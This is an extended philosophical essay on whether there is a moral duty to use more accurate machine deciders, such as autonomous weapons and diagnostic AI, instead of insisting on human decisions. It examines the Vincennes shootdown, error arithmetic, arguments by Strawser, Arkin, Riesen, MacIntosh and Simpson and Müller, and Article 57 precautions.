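# Is There a Moral Duty to Use the More Accurate Decider, Even Against Claims to Human Authority?

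## The claim and the terms it depends on

Machines now take part in decisions where a mistake can kill someone, such as selecting a target for a weapon or checking a scan for a tumour. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that when a machine would make fewer wrongful errors than a person, people have a moral duty to use it, and that anyone who still insists on a human decision does wrong and may deserve blame. Many official bodies favour keeping humans in control. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) documents that the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the EU's AI Act all call for humans to be able to overrule the machine in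 medicine.

The more accurate decider is the person, machine or team likely to make fewer wrongful errors in a stated kind of case, counting worse errors more heavily. Wrongful harm is harm to someone who is not liable to it, such as a civilian hit by mistake or a patient whose doctor missed the diagnosis. A claim to human authority is a claim that a human should make the decision, or be able to reverse it (an override), for reasons other than the human's being more accurate. Someone who wants humans in charge because humans make fewer mistakes does not disagree with the duty, since they think the human is the more accurate decider.

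### Two cases

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The attack killed 290 people, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*. The ship's radar system, Aegis, showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member kept announcing that it was diving towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking. A quick look at the console in front of him would have shown the climb, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

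Aegis was right about the altitude and the crew was wrong. That is weak support for letting Aegis make the whole decision, because it could not tell one type of aircraft from another and the Navy left identification to human judgment. The computer also added to the confusion. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that it had reassigned the track number the captain asked about to an American jet that was descending, so the answer he got was correct for that jet but not for the plane he meant.

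In the medical case, which comes from Pozzi and colleagues, a physician judges a CT scan normal but an AI system detects an abnormality. This report adds that the system makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the physician on scans like this one, and that the physician knows this but sends the patient home anyway. Nobody has much data on how often this hurts people. Pozzi and colleagues found so little written about patients harmed when a doctor overruled a correct machine that they borrowed an example from an amusement park, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's safety computer and five people suffered serious injuries.

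### The argument in steps

The case for a duty runs like this:

1. People must avoid causing wrongful harm when they can do so at reasonable cost.
2. In the kind of case at hand, the machine would cause less wrongful harm than the human.
3. No claim to human authority is weighty enough to justify the difference.
4. So insisting on a human decision is wrong, and people who insist on it knowing all this are culpable.

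Few would reject premise 1 as stated; the dispute is over how much it requires. Defenders of precise weapons connect it to a principle of unnecessary risk, roughly that nobody should expose people to danger that serves no good end. The law contains narrower versions of this idea. An attacker in war must take feasible precautions, meaning the practicable steps that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. A doctor must meet the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional. Scholars disagree about whether either rule already requires using the better machine. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once someone shows it to be superior, while Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, denies that better average performance is enough.

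Premise 2 is a factual claim that can be true of one task and false of another. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, rejects it for close ground combat. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong location in an engagement that left two Rangers wounded, but still thinks a machine could not have replaced the human judgment that failed that day. Ramos sees the sky and open sea as different because they have less clutter to confuse the sensors. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone that steered itself towards fuel canisters in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, miscalculated its path and killed three civilians. One such failure doesn't show that a human pilot would have done better over many flights, but it illustrates why someone has to demonstrate premise 2. The armies and hospitals that applied the duty would often be the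 ones declaring that their own machines had qualified, so a person could accept the argument about a single case and still distrust it as a policy.

Some versions of the argument rely on a weaker premise than premise 2. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states are obligated to deploy autonomous weapons that only match the average human-controlled system in obeying the laws of war, partly because fewer soldiers and drone pilots would suffer psychological harm. This duty doesn't require the weapons to be more accurate, so it needs its own defence.

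Most defenders of human control reject premise 3. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. But being responsible for decisions differs from making each one. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) takes seriously the possibility that a commander might answer for a weapon that selects its own targets much as commanders now answer for their troops. Anyone who denies premise 3 therefore needs to explain what a human decision adds when a human is already accountable.

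### How strong a duty

A duty to "use the machine" can mean at least three things. A duty to consult requires the decider to get the machine's answer, a duty to follow requires the decider to act on it, and a duty to replace requires removing the human from the decision. Aboard the Vincennes, a duty to consult would have meant one glance at a screen. For the CT scan, consulting means running the program and looking at the result, following means treating the scan as abnormal, and replacing means that no physician reads the scan.

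People who seem to disagree about human control are often talking about different items on this list. Ramos is happy for AI to fuse sensor feeds and flag contradictions, and says it might have changed the outcome in 2009, but opposes replacement. The AI Act, as Pozzi and colleagues quote it, requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the output of a high-risk system. That rules out full replacement but doesn't settle when the overseer ought to use the power. A doctor could have the legal power to override a system and a moral duty, in most cases, not to use it.

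Some positions also fall between consulting a system and following it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a reliable system's answer should be one weighty reason among others, rather than a replacement for the user's own reasons. In practice, this amounts to a duty to follow the system unless the question lies outside the domain where it has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not consider. Berz draws a similar distinction in law between the duty to use a diagnostic tool and the duty to act on its output.

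Replacement also comes in degrees. Under the American definition that Horowitz cites, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many warships carry close-in guns that defend against missiles, and an operator normally chooses the targets. When too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can switch the gun to automatic. The operator then no longer chooses each target but can still stop the gun with another switch.

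Premises 1 and 2 alone establish only a pro tanto duty, one with real weight that stronger reasons can outweigh. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma detection, gives a modest medical version of this duty, that doctors have a prima facie obligation to treat patients on the most accurate information available. A patient who refuses the machine may defeat that obligation. Only premise 3 turns the pro tanto duty into a final one, which determines what the person must do all things considered. Much of the writing on both sides treats a pro tanto reason as a final verdict, as if showing that lives are at stake, or that human judgment has any value, settled the matter.

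### Wrong, and to blame

Shooting down an airliner was wrong on the facts. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, nevertheless endorsed the view that the captain's decision was correct given the facts available to him and the short time he had. Both judgments can be true, because an act can be wrong given the actual facts and right given the evidence. The second judgment depends on whose evidence counts. The captain had heard reports that the aircraft was diving, while a display on his ship showed it climbing. A duty to consult makes people responsible for evidence they could easily check as well as evidence they already have.

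Consulting might not have saved the flight. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who reviewed the same file, thought it unlikely that this one item would have settled the issue.

Premise 2 also concerns evidence, because it states what people can expect of the machine before they know how a particular case turns out. An override that happens to succeed therefore doesn't refute it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the program's recommendation 104 times and gave the correct diagnosis in 33 of those cases. They were right on the facts in those 33, but whether they were right on the evidence depends on whether they could tell them apart from the other 71. Sometimes doctors plainly can tell such cases apart. *External validation of an artificial intelligence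 tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right on 76 of them.

Culpability is a further step. The Chairman concluded that culpable conduct aboard the ship did not cause the disaster, and wrote that finding errors does not necessarily suggest culpability. The captain had about four minutes between learning of a possible threat and giving the order, and he was fighting a surface battle at the time. A defence ministry that spends years choosing between weapons, with test results available, can't offer that excuse. Its officials might have a different one if they know that the machine errs less but sincerely believe that a human must decide. They would know that premise 2 is true but deny premise 3, and if premise 3 is true, their mistake is a moral one. The last half of step 4 depends on whether a moral mistake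 excuses people the way a factual one can, which is a separate dispute.

### Which errors count

Counting mistakes without weighing their severity can lead us to choose the wrong decider. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, examined 319 readings on which consultant radiologists and an AI disagreed. The AI was right in 174 and the consultants in 145. The consultants missed cancer in 157 of these readings and raised 17 false alarms, while the AI missed cancer in 66 and raised 79 false alarms. Relying on the AI would therefore have meant 91 fewer missed cancers and 62 more false alarms. Since a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up, the raw count understates the AI's advantage.

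If a weapon had exactly that profile, a false alarm would mean firing on a civilian, and a miss would mean letting a fighter go. The machine would be the worse decider if firing on a civilian were more than about one and a half times as bad as letting a fighter go, even though its errors were the same.

The idea of accuracy fits some decisions, such as treatment recommendations, much less well than it fits diagnoses, which one can score as accurate or not. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor recommends watching closely. The guidelines give no definitive answer, and the patient fears the drug.

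### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a human and a machine each decide the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and all errors are equally bad. The human makes 80 errors and the machine makes 50. In 20 cases, both are wrong. Using the machine instead of the human therefore avoids 60 errors and adds 30 new ones, which leaves 30 fewer errors overall.

If the human can override the machine, and corrects 10 of its 50 errors but also reverses 25 of its 9,950 correct answers, 50 − 10 + 25 = 65 errors remain. That is fewer than the human makes alone but more than the machine makes alone. This can happen even if the overseer is careful, because the machine is right so often that reversing about one in 400 of its correct answers adds more errors than fixing one in five of its wrong ones removes. A perfect overseer, who always knew which of the two to believe, would leave only the 20 errors that the human and the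 machine share.

The figure of 65 is invented but plausible. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of people deciding with and without AI advice. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time; when it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Applied to the 90 disagreements in the example, those rates give about 66 errors. The paper also tested an arrangement in which human and machine judge separately and a second human breaks ties. The tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 47% of the time, which in the example gives about 53 errors. These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the AIs in those datasets were right only 77% of the time.

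| Who decides | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 80 |
| Human advised by the machine, at Berger and colleagues' rates | about 66 |
| Machine with the imperfect overseer | 65 |
| Second human breaks ties, at Berger and colleagues' rates | about 53 |
| Machine alone | 50 |
| Machine with a perfect overseer | 20 |

So a comparison of human against machine leaves out most of the options. The more accurate decider may be a team, though its accuracy depends a great deal on who is in it. Adding a human doesn't always help. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which human-machine combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Still, the gap between 50 and 20 shows how much a good overseer could help, and the gap between 50 and 53 suggests that keeping a human vote may sometimes reduce accuracy very little. When the loss is that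 small, premise 3 is harder to defend, because a fairly weak claim to human authority could justify it.

Switching from the human to the machine changes who is harmed as well as how many. It spares 60 people but harms 30 who would otherwise have been fine. If errors fall at random, everyone can welcome the switch beforehand, because each person's risk drops from 0.8% to 0.5%. But errors may not fall at random. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people belong to a group that the machine's training data barely covered, and the machine makes 20 of its 50 errors on them, where the human would have made 8. Their risk rises to 2% even though the total number of errors falls. Berz worries about this for racial minorities and patients with rare conditions. The same point has a longer history in debates about war. *Just War and Robots' Killings* assumes that just war theory does not treat total welfare as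 decisive, and argues that robots may kill even so. A defender of the duty can argue the same way, but must then justify the switch to the 30 people it harms, and citing the 60 it spares is not enough.

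## Moral arguments that precise autonomous weapons must be used

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a duty to fly drones instead of crewed aircraft whenever the drones can do the job just as well. A person on the ground steers these drones, chooses the targets and fires. Strawser did not extend the duty to autonomous weapons, because he judged the objections to them strong enough to override it. Later writers have tried to take his principle further.

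### Sparing soldiers unnecessary risk

Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes what Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. It applies when one person orders another to accomplish a good goal. Other things being equal, the person giving the order must choose a means that meets these conditions:

- It does not violate the demands of justice.
- It does not make the world worse.
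- It does not expose the person carrying out the order to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps accomplish the goal in some way that less risky means cannot.

The words "good goal" limit the duty to people with a just cause, and "other things being equal" makes it pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. The conditions about justice and the state of the world cover everyone other than the soldier, including civilians. The exception at the end allows a commander to send people into danger when doing so achieves something.

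The principle is most persuasive in bomb disposal. Suppose an officer has a robot that can defuse a roadside bomb as well as a technician can, but sends the technician. The officer has acted wrongly because the risk to the technician serves no purpose. If the robot's arm is too clumsy for the bomb, sending the technician would serve a purpose, so the officer may do so. Drones similarly spare pilots from risk. Strawser concludes, in a passage that Erich Riesen quotes in the Blog of the APA article on developing autonomous weapons, that a military must use drones for any just action if they can replace piloted aircraft without a significant loss of capability. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving warriors farther from their enemies.

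But the robot makes a bomb harmless, while the drone kills people. The robot easily satisfies the conditions about justice and not making the world worse. The argument for using the drone depends mostly on those conditions, and the principle provides no way to check whether a particular strike satisfies them.

The principle doesn't apply to an army fighting an unjust war. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argues that the general duty to keep soldiers out of danger looks less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. Strawser included this limit deliberately. He told UConn Today that militaries should use drones if doing so protects a soldier and the cause is just, but that real drone bombing tends not to be ethical. But nearly every government at war believes its cause is just, so an aggressor's generals will think the duty applies to them.

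An unjust cause can also change which deaths are wrongful. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides are liable to attack. Revisionist just war theorists such as Jeff McMahan think that soldiers who fight justly for a just cause have not forfeited their right not to be killed. If the revisionists are right, an aggressor who uses a weapon that hits only soldiers still wrongs almost everyone it kills. Calling any weapon the more accurate decider would then require first settling who is liable. Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings*, citing McMahan's *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, adds the practical worry that revisionists hope soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars, and a weapon that needs few soldiers weakens that check.

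### From soldiers to civilians

Strawser's principle requires commanders to protect their soldiers, so a commander who replaces a piloted aircraft with a drone that endangers just as many civilians fully satisfies it. Hall observes in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare* that Strawser mentions precision only briefly and emphasizes lower risk to American combatants. To derive a duty to avoid wrongful deaths from a duty to protect soldiers, a defender must also assume that the weapon that takes soldiers out of danger reduces the danger to civilians.

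Strawser believes this about drones. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* quotes him telling the Guardian that all the empirical evidence shows drones tend to be more accurate. Four days later he wrote in the paper that people should separate US policy from the broader question of killing by aerial robots.

The premise is plausible if the alternative is high-altitude bombing. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody and about 500 civilians died. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who thought the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A drone removes that trade-off because it can fly low and slow with nobody aboard, and its operators get clear pictures without fearing for their lives.

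The premise looks weaker when drones are compared with soldiers on the ground. In an example Hall takes from Grégoire Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone*, a Hellfire missile kills within about 15 metres and a hand grenade within about 3, so the missile's lethal area is 25 times as large. Chamayou thinks drone supporters overlook the grenade because using one is more dangerous for American troops. He also distinguishes hitting the target from hitting only the target, since a drone might be excellent at the first but mediocre at the second. Precision also doesn't help when the target is the wrong person. Hall quotes the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who warns that air attacks depend on information from the ground, sometimes from informants pursuing private vendettas.

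Sometimes the alternative to a drone strike is no attack at all. Olsthoorn points out that states use drones in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where they would not consider sending piloted aircraft. In those cases the drone doesn't replace a less accurate weapon, so the civilians it kills are additional deaths. Whether drones are "more accurate" therefore depends on what they replace, and anyone who defends them on that ground has to name the alternative in each case.

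Walzer holds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian casualties and must accept risk to themselves when necessary to do so. A drone operator accepts no such risk. Olsthoorn thinks this is a poor reason to reject drones, since flying a piloted bomber low over a town just to prove the crew's courage might put both the crew and the townspeople in more danger. That reply seems right, but it depends on the drone being safer for the town. When protecting the soldier raises the danger to civilians, Walzer's requirement applies fully.

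Little of this evidence applies to autonomous weapons. Drones have advantages largely because they give a human operator a better view and more time. An autonomous weapon may have the same view, but it works without the operator's judgment, so its defenders need separate evidence that it would harm fewer civilians.

### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and related papers, the roboticist Arkin defends autonomous weapons mainly as a way to protect civilians. Fear, anger, frustration and the wish for revenge contribute to soldiers' atrocities and fatal mistakes, and engineers can build machines without these emotions. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target, where a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin believes that machines can eventually obey the laws of war better than most soldiers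 do, though he doesn't expect them ever to behave perfectly in battle. He argues that an outright ban now would be premature because people have a moral imperative to use technology to reduce atrocities and mistakes.

This argument yields a conditional, pro tanto duty. Arkin favours a moratorium until researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefit is real, and would not oppose a ban if machines could not reduce civilian casualties. The argument is therefore unusually easy to test, because the same concern for civilians would count against the machines if they turned out to be worse.

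But emotion explains only some wrongful deaths. A machine that never gets angry will not massacre a village in revenge, but it may still mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle. The Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner's altitude looks like the kind of error under stress that Arkin wants to eliminate. Yet with the same sensors, a machine unaffected by stress still could not have identified the type of aircraft.

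Emotions also stop people from shooting. Olsthoorn retells how the poet Robert Graves chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing during the First World War. The man was a legitimate target, so on the usual view sparing him prevented no wrongful death. But the same reluctance presumably saves some civilians too, so a fair comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons has to count the people soldiers spare out of pity as well as those they kill in anger.

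Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* restates Arkin's standard as doing better than the average soldier, and cites a 2006 Surgeon General's study as the evidence behind it. A study of troops can show how badly people behave in war, but the comparison also requires evidence of how well a machine would behave, which such a study can't provide.

The average soldier is also a low standard. The average includes people whom a decent army would retrain or discharge, so a machine that beats it may still do worse than a well-trained soldier with good information. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* instead requires a weapon to act as a responsible combatant would and to minimize incidental harm to civilians, which a weapon could fail to do even if it outperformed the average soldier.

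*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable for treating reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. The criticism applies equally to supporters who call the weapons better. A weapon might distinguish tanks from buses almost perfectly but be bad at recognising surrender, so a commander could not rely on a single average to decide whether to send it into a town.

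Arkin's reasoning still shapes the debate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the view that restricting autonomous weapons becomes ethically problematic if they could kill fewer innocent people than human-controlled ones, and the opposing worry that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has defended a similar view against critics who appeal to human qualities such as moral judgment. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller, replies that even critics with no faith in human goodness can reasonably doubt that machines will fit the laws of war, because people designed those laws around human capacities and limitations.

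Heller has answered that rejecting these weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties is ethically problematic. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the commentary gives a reason to doubt that machines will do better and Heller considers what follows if they do. Saying only that machines won't fit the law therefore doesn't answer Heller's hypothetical. To refuse the machine even if it did better, a critic has to defend some claim to human authority.

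*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that fewer war crimes would count in favour of these weapons, but suggests that the main threat comes from their use in asymmetric conflicts and by non-state groups, including criminals. If so, comparing robots with regular soldiers could be accurate for conventional armies but leave out the situations where most of the harm would occur.

### Sparing soldiers trauma and guilt

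Riesen accepts Strawser's principle but thinks Strawser applied it too narrowly. An operator bombing from a bunker in Nevada is already about as safe from death as a combatant can be, so an autonomous weapon can hardly reduce the lethal risk. But soldiers also suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Riesen therefore argues that a state should avoid exposing its soldiers to unnecessary moral and psychological risk as well as lethal risk.

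Riesen argues that states are obligated to deploy autonomous weapons even if they only match the average human-operated system, such as a drone. If a weapon distinguishes civilians, recognises surrender and limits collateral damage as reliably as those systems do, using it would leave fewer people making life-and-death decisions. Riesen thinks no other feasible method reduces the moral and psychological risks of those decisions as much.

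Riesen uses "moral risk" to mean the danger that a soldier will become a wrongdoer and deserve blame. Writers on moral uncertainty, however, use the phrase for the risk of acting wrongly because one's moral view, rather than one's factual belief, is mistaken. A pilot who knows that killing civilians is wrong, but kills one through carelessness, illustrates Riesen's kind of risk without being mistaken about morality. "Risk of culpability" is a clearer name for it.

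To show that this risk matters, Riesen imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either a single commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes. Both are equally likely to get the moral question right. Riesen prefers the panel because, if the strike is wrong, more people share the blame. On this view, being twice as culpable is more than twice as bad, much as one person's agony is worse than many people's mild aches.

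Sharing culpability among a panel reduces its total badness only if blame divides among the people who share it. Suppose the badness of each person's culpability is the square of its amount. The total is 121 if a commander carries 11 units alone, but only 11 if 11 panel members carry one unit each. Yet many people would say that when 11 robbers plan and carry out a murder together, each is guilty of murder, not of an eleventh of one. If each panel member likewise carries all 11 units, the total is 11 × 121 = 1,331, far more than the commander's 121.

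Riesen thinks autonomous weapons would spread blame in the same way, from young soldiers to the companies that build the weapons, the officials who approve them and the bodies that set the standards. Riesen concedes that spreading responsibility could make a human pilot more careless, but argues that it can't change how a machine behaves. That is true once the machine is in the field. But Riesen wants to divide the blame among the people who design the machine, test it and decide how many mistakes to tolerate, and sharing the blame could make them more careless.

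The claim that no other feasible method would work is also doubtful. By Riesen's own reasoning, a panel would spread blame while humans still made every decision. Panels are too slow for most combat, but shorter tours, larger crews and better psychological care don't have that problem. Riesen would have to show that a substantial risk would remain even with these measures.

A further objection to the bar of average performance is that if the weapon only matches human-operated systems, civilians gain nothing and all the benefit goes to the soldiers of the state that owns it. Riesen's second argument addresses this. Just war theory requires armies to use non-lethal force when they can achieve their objective that way without unnecessary risk to soldiers. Human soldiers can rarely meet that condition, because holding fire or trying to disarm an enemy may get them killed. A robot has no life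 to lose, so it can wait, even under fire, and aim to disable. Riesen cites John Canning's proposal for a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a civilian carrying a gun for protection would lose the gun but survive.

This second argument is more attractive than the first, and it implies that the first sets too low a standard. If robots can be more cautious than soldiers, a robot that merely matches them is taking fewer precautions than it could. Riesen suggests that we might require less collateral damage and greater confidence before an attack. Some philosophers go further and argue that, with no soldier at risk, killing is unnecessary and only non-lethal autonomous weapons are permissible. The second argument also applies to remotely controlled robots, as Riesen admits, so it doesn't by itself favour removing the operator.

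Riesen uses the word "obligated" but defends only a pro tanto duty, and explicitly declines to give an all-things-considered verdict. The practical conclusion is that states should keep researching these weapons and not ban them yet. The argument is aimed particularly at people who already accept Strawser's case for drones. They need to explain why reducing a soldier's risk of death creates a duty but reducing the same soldier's risk of trauma does not. They can fairly answer that trauma matters too, but not enough to justify giving up human judgment over killing.

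### Whether a last human check is worth having

Human control often means that a person has a final chance to stop the weapon, as a governor can halt an execution by telephone. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, argues that keeping this chance sometimes does more harm than good. MacIntosh values "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. MacIntosh says that we would choose a good robot over a bad human if the human would kill someone who did not deserve it and the robot would not.

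MacIntosh assumes a decider with morally acceptable goals who maximises moral expected utility. For each possible action, the decider multiplies the moral value of every possible outcome by its probability if the action is taken, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Leaving open an opportunity to reconsider is one of these actions, so it also has an expected value. If only errors mattered in the earlier example of ten thousand cases, the decider should refuse the imperfect overseer, who left more errors than the machine alone, and keep the perfect one.

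MacIntosh describes more than a dozen situations in which a last human check might do harm. A commander may judge most clearly when launching the weapon, and expect to be confused or wrongly squeamish later. A radio link that lets the operator recall a weapon may also let an enemy take it over. Waiting for approval of each target may slow a defence so much that the wrong people die. Like Riesen, MacIntosh counts the damage that killing does to the killer, and would sometimes have a machine carry out a necessary but traumatic killing to protect a person's conscience.

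One of MacIntosh's examples is a system that defends an aircraft carrier. It shoots down whatever appears on radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that don't identify themselves as civilian. MacIntosh reasons that nothing needs to be over a carrier, so anything there is an enemy. The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how dangerous it is to build a weapon on the assumption that civilians will never be in a certain place.

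Some of MacIntosh's other examples have little to do with precise targeting. A bullet can't be recalled, but it doesn't select its target. He also uses the traditional rationale for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that it would save more lives than it took, to illustrate a mission one should not call off, though he takes no position on whether that was the real reason. An argument that could justify those bombings supports any weapon that produces the best total outcome, even if it is imprecise and doesn't reduce civilian harm in each attack.

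MacIntosh's reasoning supports a duty to use autonomous weapons in some cases, although MacIntosh mostly concludes only that using them can be "appropriate", which sounds like a permission. Someone who must maximise moral expected utility, and has already counted every moral consideration, has no further reason to weigh. If using the machine has higher moral expected utility than the alternatives, the duty to use it is therefore final. In earlier work, MacIntosh argued that we are required to automate the administration and enforcement of law as much as possible, because engineers can design machines without human biases and failings.

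This strong conclusion assumes that everything morally important can be included in the sum. MacIntosh allows that death by robot might be bad in itself, but answers that one should still grab a hot doorknob to escape a burning building. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a bad feature settles the matter, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a civilian has a right that other people's gains cannot outweigh. The duty also depends on how reliable the estimates are. MacIntosh accepts that a commander who learns that many more people will die than predicted has to reconsider, and that landmines are wrong when nobody has planned how to deactivate them after the war.

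### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller, who reject adding up lives, work from James Lenman's Precaution Thesis. Under this principle, people who impose risks on others must take all reasonable precautions and aim them at the safety of each affected person, in a way they can justify to that person, so lowering the total number of deaths is not enough.

The policies below show the difference. Each covers 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Simpson and Müller take policies E and F from Lenman and add G and H.

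| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of everyone else. Those people can reasonably object. G distributes its benefits unequally, but it makes everyone safer than at the start. H would be fairer than G if it were available. When it isn't, refusing G would leave people in greater danger just because others had gained more.

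An objector can say that autonomous weapons resemble F, because one country keeps its soldiers safe at home and exposes the other country's civilians to a new danger without their consent. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians' risk should be compared with the risk they would face from an army of human soldiers, rather than with peace. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if it lowers their total chance of drowning. If autonomous weapons lower the civilians' risk and eliminate the soldiers' risk, the result resembles G.

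That reply, like the case for drones, depends on a war taking place either way. On that assumption, Simpson and Müller set two requirements. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. If nobody can build a weapon that never attacks a civilian, then one that attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible. Some of those deaths would be nobody's fault, as when a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood.

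Simpson and Müller's requirements are stricter than Riesen's in one way, since a weapon that merely matches human performance fails them. They also rule out raising the risk to enemy civilians in order to lower the risk to an army's own troops. Their first requirement is weaker in another way, because it compares the weapon with an all-human army, while Riesen compares it with human-operated systems such as drones. A robot could be safer for civilians than infantry but more dangerous than a drone with a careful operator. The requirement of the lowest feasible risk would have to exclude that robot, and it does so only if keeping an operator counts as a feasible option.

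Simpson and Müller think some weapons could meet their conditions. The easiest cases are weapons used where civilians rarely go, such as under water, in space or on nearly uninhabited land. They also suggest systems that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive heat signatures and shapes, or pickup trucks with mounted heavy guns.

The case of the pickup trucks shows a gap in the argument. Suppose such a weapon halves the risk to civilians as a whole, but sometimes mistakes a truck carrying pipes for one carrying a gun. People who haul pipes for a living may then face more danger than they did from human soldiers. For them the weapon resembles policy F, even though for civilians on average it resembles G. The Precaution Thesis concerns each affected person, so comparing average risks across all enemy civilians isn't enough. Simpson and Müller's premise seems to require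 a comparison for each group the weapon might treat differently, which is much harder to provide.

Simpson and Müller defend only a qualified permission to use autonomous weapons. Their two requirements are necessary conditions for just use, and they leave open whether other objections, such as the danger that these weapons make war too likely, defeat the case for permission. But the Precaution Thesis may commit them to more than a permission. An army of human soldiers also imposes risk on civilians, so it too must take all reasonable precautions. If an autonomous weapon would make every group of civilians safer without imposing an unreasonable burden, a commander who sends soldiers instead has neglected a precaution and owes those civilians an explanation. The commander would then have a pro tanto duty to use the weapon, and that duty would not depend on adding up lives or on the safety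 of the commander's own troops.

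## Whether the law of war requires the more precise weapon

The commander in Simpson and Müller's argument neglects a moral precaution. The law of war lists its own precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013) treats the article as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The article does not mention autonomous weapons, so whether it ever requires them depends on how its general rule about choosing weapons applies when one of the weapons picks its own targets.

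### What an attacker must do

Article 57 begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. It then gives more specific duties to the people who plan or decide on an attack:

1. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection.
2. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics ("means and methods") to avoid incidental harm to civilians, or at least minimise it.
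3. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality.
4. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.
5. They must warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit a warning.
6. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An army that could disrupt enemy communications equally well by hitting transmission lines or substations has to hit whichever is safer for civilians.

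The second duty requires more than proportionality. Suppose a command post is important enough to justify an attack that would probably kill four civilians, but the attacker also has a weapon that would achieve the same aim and probably kill one. Proportionality permits either weapon, but the duty to take precautions rules out the more harmful one if using the other is feasible.

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The test is what a reasonable attacker would do. The military circumstances include the danger to the attacker's own forces and competing demands for scarce equipment. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a surveillance drone that could help identify a target but would do more good elsewhere, perhaps by protecting more civilians.

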